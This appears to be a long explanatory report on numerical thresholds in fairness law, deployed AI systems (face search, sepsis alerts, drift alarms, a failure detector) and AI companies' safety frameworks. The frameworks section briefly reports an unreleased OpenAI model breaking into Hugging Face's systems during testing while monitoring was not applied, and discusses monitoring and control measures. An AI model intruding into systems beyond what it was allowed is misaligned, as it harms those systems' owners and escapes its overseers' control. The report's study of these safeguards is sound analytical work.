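New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, uses impact ratios but sets no threshold for them. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and report its impact ratios, and must publish a summary of the results. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply. A reader who knows the federal four-fifths rule may well treat a ratio of 0.79 as a failure.

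The auditor must also report ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. The EEOC did not require these ratios in 1979. They can reveal differences that do not show up in the broader groups, but these subgroups are smaller, so chance will produce more low ratios.

Many tools score candidates and leave the selection to the employer. The city's rules for these tools compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This adds another cut-off, which may be far from the one the employer uses. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of the first group and 46% of the second score above the median, a ratio of 85%. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is about 66%.

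### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, and the EEOC has since done so. The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, in an opinion that called the EEOC's guidelines inconsistent with Title VII and the Constitution. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026), the department argued that the guidelines can make employers liable for unequal results alone, and so push them to decide by race to protect themselves. Both this objection and Raghavan and Kim's concern about incentives involve people adjusting decisions to satisfy a statistic.

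Two other federal bodies removed their versions of the Uniform Guidelines that summer and autumn. The EEOC's version, which matters most to private employers, was still in effect on October 16, when the agency sent a final rule to the White House for review. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that the rule would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts, which probably include those on identifying adverse impact. The EEOC planned for the change to take effect in January 2027. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) reports that on October 28 the agency also voted to withdraw its guidance on applicants' criminal records. That guidance had warned employers that an arrest does not establish that a crime occurred, and the agencies' 1979 example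 of a misleading ratio involved a ban based on arrest records.

Title VII remains in force despite these changes. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, and state regulators can still bring them under state laws. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) adds that the same statistics can serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC now prioritizes. Employers therefore still have reasons to calculate impact ratios.

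The Justice Department objected to liability based on unequal results, and that objection would apply equally to a threshold of 70% or 90%. The government may therefore withdraw the four-fifths rule without anyone having settled whether 80% was a good threshold. Withdrawal would not remove the number from the fairness toolkits, because their developers would have to do that themselves.

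## Default settings in deployed systems and what tests of them found

When a fairness toolkit suggests an 80% threshold, users who don't change it accept it by default. Many deployed AI systems depend on such settings, including the score at which a face search reports a match or a hospital system alerts a nurse. Researchers can test these settings more directly than a legal threshold for future models, because the systems produce results every day and researchers can count the errors.

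### The 0.5 default

Software that sorts cases into two classes commonly flags a case when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, as scikit-learn does by default. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested this cut-off on Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of words. They asked Jev whether other AI models' outputs showed any of ten kinds of failure, including deception, leaks of private information and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. The cases came from 44 existing benchmarks, along with labels for which outputs were failures.

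They scored the results by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. If TP is the number of failures correctly flagged, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives, then:

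F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the earlier example of eight models tested for hacking ability, F1 is 0.80 with a cut-off of 40, 0.75 at 60 and 0.67 at 80, even though each cut-off misclassifies two models. F1 counts the harmful models caught but not the harmless models released, so anyone who chooses a cut-off by F1 has already judged which results matter.

Jev's median F1 was 0.706 with the cut-off at 0.5. The median rose to 0.793 when Guo and colleagues fitted a separate cut-off for each benchmark using ten labelled cases, and to 0.822 when they chose the cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

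The default did badly mainly where Jev ranked the cases well but gave nearly all of them low probabilities. If a detector gives real failures a probability of about 0.3 and everything else about 0.1, a cut-off of 0.5 catches none of the failures and a cut-off of 0.2 catches them all. Jev's probabilities were close to the true failure rates across all the benchmarks combined, but on a typical benchmark its average probability was about 12 percentage points away from the actual share of failures. A detector can therefore be accurate on average and still need a different cut-off in each setting.

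The improvement was not universal, though. Some benchmarks had validated labels, meaning that the label followed from a known right answer or someone had compared the benchmark's scoring with human judgement.

| Labels | Median F1 at 0.5 | Median F1 with a cut-off fitted on half of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.822 |
| Not validated | 0.678 | 0.853 |
| Validated | 0.721 | 0.694 |

Guo and colleagues found faulty labels in three benchmarks. On the validated labels, the default cut-off of 0.5 did as well as the fitted one, and fitting on only ten cases lowered F1 by 0.025. Part of the overall gain from fitting may therefore come from matching each benchmark's own scoring, including its mistakes. Guo and colleagues still recommend fitting the cut-off on ten labelled cases, but their results support testing the default more strongly than replacing it automatically.

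### Amazon's 80% default for face matching

Amazon's Rekognition service compares a photograph with a stored collection of faces and returns those whose similarity score meets a minimum, which is 80% unless the customer changes it. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested this default at a total cost of $12.33. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, explains that the ACLU built a database of 25,000 arrest photographs and searched it for every senator and representative. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, about 5%, with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

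Amazon objected to the setting the ACLU had used. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for photographs of hot dogs, chairs and animals, but that Amazon advised police to use at least 95%. An Amazon manager then recommended 99% in a blog post and reported that Amazon had found no false matches when it repeated the test with a collection 30 times as large.

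Amazon's result supports the claim that a stricter setting prevents false matches. It doesn't show how many real matches the stricter setting would miss, because measuring that requires searches for people who are in the database. The ACLU's test showed what a customer would get with the default settings. The ACLU also pointed out that Amazon's website used an 80% score in an example of verifying users by their faces.

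*About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that the percentage score only compares matches within one system. A score of 80% does not mean that four matches in five are correct. POGO also found that Amazon publicly told police to use high thresholds while privately encouraging them to use lower ones for investigative leads. Amazon had worked with a police department in Oregon to develop a version that listed the closest faces, however low their scores.

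Amazon suspended police use of its face matching in 2020. Its current documentation, AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, still gives 80% as the default for other customers.

### A police threshold that went up and came down again

British police use a different system to search about 19 million custody photographs. They submit a picture, for example from a security camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the system.

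The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes that test. The laboratory, the UK's national centre for measurement, photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The database included the volunteer's photograph in 3,513 searches, where the software should have found it, but not in another 3,914, where any face returned was a false positive.

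| Match threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches that returned a wrong person | The same, for Black women | The same, for white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 would find fewer than one extra person in a hundred and produce 12 times as many false positives. Raising it to 0.90 removes the false positives, but at that setting the software missed some groups more often than others, finding 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

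A false positive can make someone in the database a suspect because they resemble the person in the submitted picture. People wrongly matched usually belong to the same demographic group as the person pictured, so the demographic mix of the pictures police submit also affects who appears in the results. The laboratory found that this mix could matter more than the software's bias.

Police leaders knew about the bias long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises an official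 inspection, instead dates both the announcement of the higher threshold and its reversal to November 2024.

According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56% to 14%. The documents acknowledged that the change greatly reduced the bias but said it had badly damaged operational effectiveness.

The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the setting in use, but the Home Office said that at the police setting the software returned the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person was in the database. Based on the laboratory's figures, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

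If so, the test results cannot by themselves explain the fall from 56% to 14%, because raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven in every hundred correct matches among the volunteers. Most of the results that disappeared may have been false matches, in which case the forces lost little of value. Or real police pictures may be much worse than the volunteers' photographs, so that correct matches also get low scores. The National Physical Laboratory warned that police might have to adjust the threshold for image quality.

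The forces would have needed to count how many possible matches turned out to be correct before and after the change to decide between these explanations. Inspectors later reported that forces generally could not clearly show that face searches had improved their performance. The complaint about lost leads may have been justified, but the fall in the number of results was poor evidence for it.

Another reason for caution about the test figures is that the police database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test, and a search of more faces has more chances to find a close resemblance. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes the laboratory's test of another company's system, in which storing ten times as many faces raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

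Unlike most adopters of the thresholds described so far, the police had a proper study and knew its findings when they chose. Such a choice can be legitimate, since a missed match may leave a violent offender free. Jones (2026), in *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. However, outsiders could not examine how the police had weighed the two. The Home Office received draft findings in March 2024 and a final report in April 2025, as Jones told Parliament in another answer, but published them only in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it of the bias until the week before.

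A test had the opposite effect on live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. In the laboratory's 2023 test of the system that London's Metropolitan Police use, thresholds of 0.64 and above produced no false positives. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that thresholds of 0.60 to 0.62 produced eight, with no significant difference between groups. At 0.58 and below, significantly more Black people than white or Asian people had false positives. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the force raised its threshold from a minimum of 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024.

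Essex Police then cited 0.6 in an impact assessment, although they used a different company's software, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out. Each system has its own scale, so the figure had no meaning for the Essex system, which ran at 55. The system identified 89% of people on the watchlist when the laboratory later tested it at that setting, but 50.7% at the same setting in a University of Cambridge field trial with paid actors. Even a test of the right software at the right threshold can therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on the street.

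### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, built a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It developed the model using 405,000 patient records from three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8.

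*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, where a committee had set the alert threshold at 6. The study compared scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with records of which patients developed sepsis.

| | Score reached 6 | Score stayed below 6 | Total |
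|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity (recall) was 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It also produced about seven false alarms for every correct one, which may lead staff to start ignoring the alarms. Most of the correct alerts added little, because doctors had already recognised the danger. The model identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 cases.

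A different cut-off would not have solved the problem, because it would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Wong and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked patients using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

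Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. This objection is fair regarding the alert level, although Michigan had chosen a value within Epic's range. It does not apply to the finding about ranking, because changing the alert level does not change the order of the patients. The study covered one hospital and used its own definition of when sepsis begins, so the results could be better or worse elsewhere.

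Conditions can also change after a hospital chooses its alert level. In another 2021 study, Wong and colleagues counted how often scores reached 6 at 24 American hospitals as the first COVID-19 patients arrived. Alerts per day rose by 43%, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the new alerts may have been correct, since severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But an alert level that was manageable in February 2020 might have produced more alerts than staff could handle by April.

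Epic changed the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the company now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and had made the model depend less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Relying on antibiotic orders had been a weakness because a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection.

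Later research on the original model supports this last change. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, including those calculated after the patient had sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who used the first figure would have concluded that the model worked well, even though that figure includes scores calculated too late to serve as an early warning.

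### Drift alarms at 0.1 and 0.25

The change in hospital patients in 2020 is an example of drift, in which the cases a model receives come to differ from those its developers used to build it. Many organisations watch for drift with the population stability index (PSI), a statistic from credit scoring. The analyst divides a variable, such as applicants' credit scores, into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin at two times. If *p* is a bin's share in the original sample and *q* its share in the new one, then:

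PSI = sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose each of ten bins originally held 10% of the cases, and one then rose to 15% while another fell to 5%. The first adds 0.05 × ln(1.5), or about 0.020, and the second adds −0.05 × ln(0.5), or about 0.035, so the PSI is about 0.055.

By custom, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as no important change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change that deserves a look, and anything higher as a major one. The custom makes no allowance for the number of cases, although two random samples from an unchanged population always differ a little, and small samples differ more. Yurdakul and Naranjo (2020), in *Statistical Properties of the Population Stability Index*, worked out how the index behaves when nothing has changed. With *B* bins and samples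 of *n* and *m* cases, its average is approximately:

(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins and two samples of 100, the average is 9 × 0.02, or 0.18, which is well inside the "moderate change" band even though no drift has occurred. With two samples of 10,000, the average is 9 × 0.0002, or about 0.002. The same theory gives the approximate chance of a false alarm.

| Cases in each sample | Average PSI without drift | Chance of exceeding 0.1 | Chance of exceeding 0.25 |
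|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | almost none | almost none |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | almost none | almost none |

A small clinic that compares 100 patients a month with an earlier 100 would therefore get a false alarm in most months. A large bank can instead miss real changes. In the example above, where two bins changed by five percentage points each, samples of 10,000 would leave no doubt that the population had changed, but the PSI of 0.055 would not set off an alarm.

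Replacing 0.1 with a limit that depends on sample size would fix the false alarms. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the limit would be about 0.34 with samples of 100 and 0.0034 with samples of 10,000. The second limit would flag changes far too small to matter, so a large organisation has reason to want a fixed minimum. To justify 0.1 as that minimum, it would have to show that its model keeps working when the PSI is below 0.1. The PSI alone can't show this, because it measures how much the cases have changed, not whether the predictions have become worse.

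### The rule that a person must check the output

Organisations often respond to doubts about a system's accuracy by requiring a person to review its output, a rule of thumb that involves no numerical threshold. The Home Office relied on this rule when it published the police test, explaining that a trained operator and then an investigating officer examine every possible match, and that police must look for other evidence before they act. The laboratory had tested only the software and did not study whether the reviewers corrected its bias.

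*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to disagree with the algorithm, and some required meaningful human input. Green concluded from earlier research that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies can cause harm, because the promise of human review makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and to blame front-line staff when those systems fail. He would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

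White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of similar faces that software had picked from a large passport database. Participants had to find the person shown in another photograph or report that the person was absent. When the photographs were of adults, participants were wrong more than half of the time. Passport officers who used such software in their daily work did no better than students. The task is hard because software that searches millions of faces returns the closest lookalikes, and the reviewer has to tell them apart. A group of highly trained specialists were 20 percentage points more accurate, which suggests that choosing the right reviewer matters more than simply having one.

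Newer experiments in medicine planted errors to see whether reviewers would notice them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast X-rays after seeing suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that they believed came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
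| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so an organisation that looked only at overall accuracy might not notice which reviewers could catch errors.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explaining an AI model's advice helps clinicians judge it. They had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy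 was still 9.1 points below the level without AI. The clinicians did not reliably reject the advice, although many of these images highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

These experiments included far more errors than a reviewer would normally see, and participants knew that no patient would suffer. It is unclear which way this biases the results, because real consequences may make people more careful, but people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Review may still be useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A reviewer is most likely to help where people are better than the system, or where the system can refer its least certain cases to the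 reviewer. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's decisions with probabilities furthest from 0.5, its median accuracy rose from 79% to 93%, so a person could concentrate on the other half.

The official inspection of British police face searches found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to confirm a possible match through further enquiries, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a press release from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the police database, which Biometric Update reported alongside the inspection, about a third wrongly thought a match counts as legal evidence of identity or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

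Each force is also supposed to audit 1% of its face-search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces had audited the correct number, while ten had audited more and 22 had sent incomplete figures or none. Inspectors found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. They could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners in England and Wales, had said in response to the laboratory's report that the absence of evidence of harm was "more by luck than design".

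In most of these cases, people relied on a rule long before anyone tested it under the conditions in which they used it. British police had used their current face-search software since 2021, but the Home Office did not commission the laboratory's test until the winter of 2023. Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's model when Wong and colleagues published their results. Credit analysts had relied on the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 for many years before anyone worked out how often they produce false alarms. That calculation required only the number of bins and the sample sizes, so it could have been done without new data.

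## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. Police forces and hospitals can count a system's mistakes once they start using it, but some of these thresholds are for disasters that have never happened, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help. Some frameworks contain precise numbers, and Anthropic has revised or dropped several of its numbers since it published its first framework in September 2023.

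### From a threat to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It illustrates the steps in a typical framework:

1. The company describes a threat. Here, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, use a model to make and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
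2. It sets a capability threshold, in this case that the model can "significantly help" such people.
3. It chooses tests that stand in for the threshold, because nobody can let volunteers try to build the weapon. Evaluators might ask the model questions about biology, or run an uplift study on a harmless task.
4. It decides which test results call for action.
5. It applies safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model.

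A number can enter at any of these steps, and the evidence needed to support it is different each time.

| Step | Example of a number | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers with millions of dollars to spend | Knowledge of who might attempt such an attack |
| Capability threshold | AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | A link between that ability and harm |
| Test | New tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute | Measurements of how quickly abilities change |
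| Result that calls for action | A pass mark on a biology test | A comparison of test scores with what people can then do |
| Safeguards | The share of dangerous requests that may get past a filter | Trials in which testers attack the filter |

Anthropic no longer sets in advance the test result that would require stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began requiring its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons for flexibility, but a reader of the policy can't tell which result would lead to stronger safeguards, or whether the company changed its standard after seeing a result.

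### How often to test

The first version of Anthropic's policy required new tests each time a model's effective compute had risen fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as many operations, and better algorithms make each one worth three of the old ones, effective compute rises ninefold. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer between the model Anthropic had tested and the dangerous level.

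If a model would need more than six times its effective compute to become dangerous, and the company tests again after a fourfold increase, a margin of at least 1.5 times remains when the new tests begin. This is a reason to make the buffer (six) larger than the testing interval (four), but it doesn't support either value, because a buffer of 15 and an interval of ten would leave the same margin.

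To use the buffer, Anthropic also had to measure the distance to the dangerous level, which it could not do. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. In October 2024 it dropped both the buffer and the figure of 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

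It kept the fourfold interval at that point but extended the accompanying time limit from three months to six months of improvements made after a model's main training. The three-month limit had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and they had missed one deadline by three days. So the six-month figure reflects how long good testing takes, and the explanation of the change contains no estimate of how dangerous a model could become in that time.

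Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold interval too. Its 2026 policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Unlike a limit in effective compute, a limit in months allows more growth in effective compute between reports when progress speeds up. In the policy's illustration, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, but 81-fold if the pace of progress doubles.

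| Growth in effective compute | Time for a fourfold rise | Rise in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold a year | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
| 81-fold a year | 3.8 months | 9-fold |

Faster progress would have brought tests forward automatically under the old rule. Whether it does so under the new rule depends on the company judging a model to be "significantly more capable", which the policy does not quantify.

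### When tests cannot rule a danger out

Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels (Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*). In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, mainly to protect against chemical and biological weapons, without having established that any model had crossed the threshold.

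Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining the policy's February rewrite, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in judging biological risk. The company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either, because knowing biology is only part of making a weapon.

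An uplift trial should provide better evidence, since it measures what people can do with the model's help. Researchers often express the result as a multiple. If two people out of ten complete a task without the model and five out of ten complete it with the model, the multiple is 2.5. One more success in the unaided group would lower it to 1.7, and one fewer would raise it to 5. If a company had set its threshold at a multiple of three, a single participant could change its decision. Larger trials are more precise but slower. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial and still found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

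Applying the safeguards anyway was cautious, but it also changed the threshold in practice. The company now acts when it can't show that a model lacks the ability, which may be well before the model has it. The worse the company's tests are, the earlier it will act, because it can rule out less. The people harmed by acting too early include legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the filters block.

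OpenAI took the same approach to biology in 2025 and to hacking in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In August, after preliminary tests of its forthcoming model Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, with more evidence, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human direction. This definition includes no number, and evaluators could disagree about how many systems are "many".

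A threshold also fails to protect anyone if a company underestimates its model and doesn't watch it closely. In July 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not applied its new monitoring to that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires the monitoring when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI can test the 30-minute target more directly than a capability threshold, by staging an incident and timing the alarm.

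### Twice as fast or five times as fast

Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, since dangerous abilities could then appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. In 2025 OpenAI set its Critical level for self-improvement at producing a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's current threshold is met if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if overall AI capabilities start to improve twice as fast, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

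"Twice as fast" needs a careful definition because progress compounds. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute rises ninefold in a normal year, so two years' progress in one year means an 81-fold rise (9 × 9). Doubling the multiple instead would put the threshold at 18-fold, which is only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

Anthropic adopted the doubling rule in February 2026 and has clarified it twice. In April it specified that the rule refers to the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers, which makes a large difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation by METR, in which employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. But METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice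 as fast as before.

In July Anthropic added that the overall pace of progress must rise. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, and AI kept it steady, then AI would have doubled the pace. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold met, because a steady trend might simply continue. It admitted that the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize". These changes make it clearer what to measure, but Anthropic still gives no reason in the policy for choosing a factor of two over 1.5 or three.

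METR estimated more exactly that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of two lies inside that interval, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The estimate also depends on which models are included. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about risk.

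In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic declared in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes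 or expects. Counting expected progress gives an earlier warning, but it makes the decision depend on a forecast by the company that the threshold is supposed to constrain.

Anthropic would not have been close to OpenAI's threshold of five, since even the top of METR's interval is only 2.8. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's threshold concerns the time between generations of models and uses 2024 as its baseline. OpenAI may also have wanted its highest level to come later than an early warning. Still, two leading companies that fear the same development have set thresholds 2.5 times apart, so a reader can't treat either number as a settled finding about where the danger begins.

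Crossing Anthropic's threshold has few automatic consequences. The company must get an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. It must delay development only in certain situations, for example if it can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic's policy allows such a pause whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

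### How the frameworks came to resemble one another

Anthropic hoped other companies would copy its policy in a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, many more companies promised to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve had done so and six others had not. METR, the Frontier Model Forum and the UK government's AI safety institute each published a comparison of the frameworks' common elements, which made it easier for a company to see what its competitors had included. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU now require companies to have such documents.

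The similarity would be evidence about danger if the companies had tested their models separately and found that serious risks began at about the same level of ability. But companies can adopt the same categories and phrases without that finding. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four kinds of risk, typically drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most did not explain why they chose those risks and not others. OpenAI and Meta gave criteria, such as that a risk must be plausible, severe and new, but neither explained why the risks it excluded failed to meet them.

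Cohere is an exception. It declined to cover radiological and nuclear weapons or AI systems that copy themselves, arguing that studies of these dangers lacked mature methods and often lacked a clear account of how harm would occur. Cohere at least based its choice of risks on the state of the evidence, which most of the frameworks don't do. But immature research can't show that a danger is absent, so it is a better reason to do more research than to ignore the risk.

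On biology, the companies come closer to agreement based on evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their own models and decided to act before they were certain. If their tests shared weaknesses, though, the two results would be weaker evidence than two independent ones.

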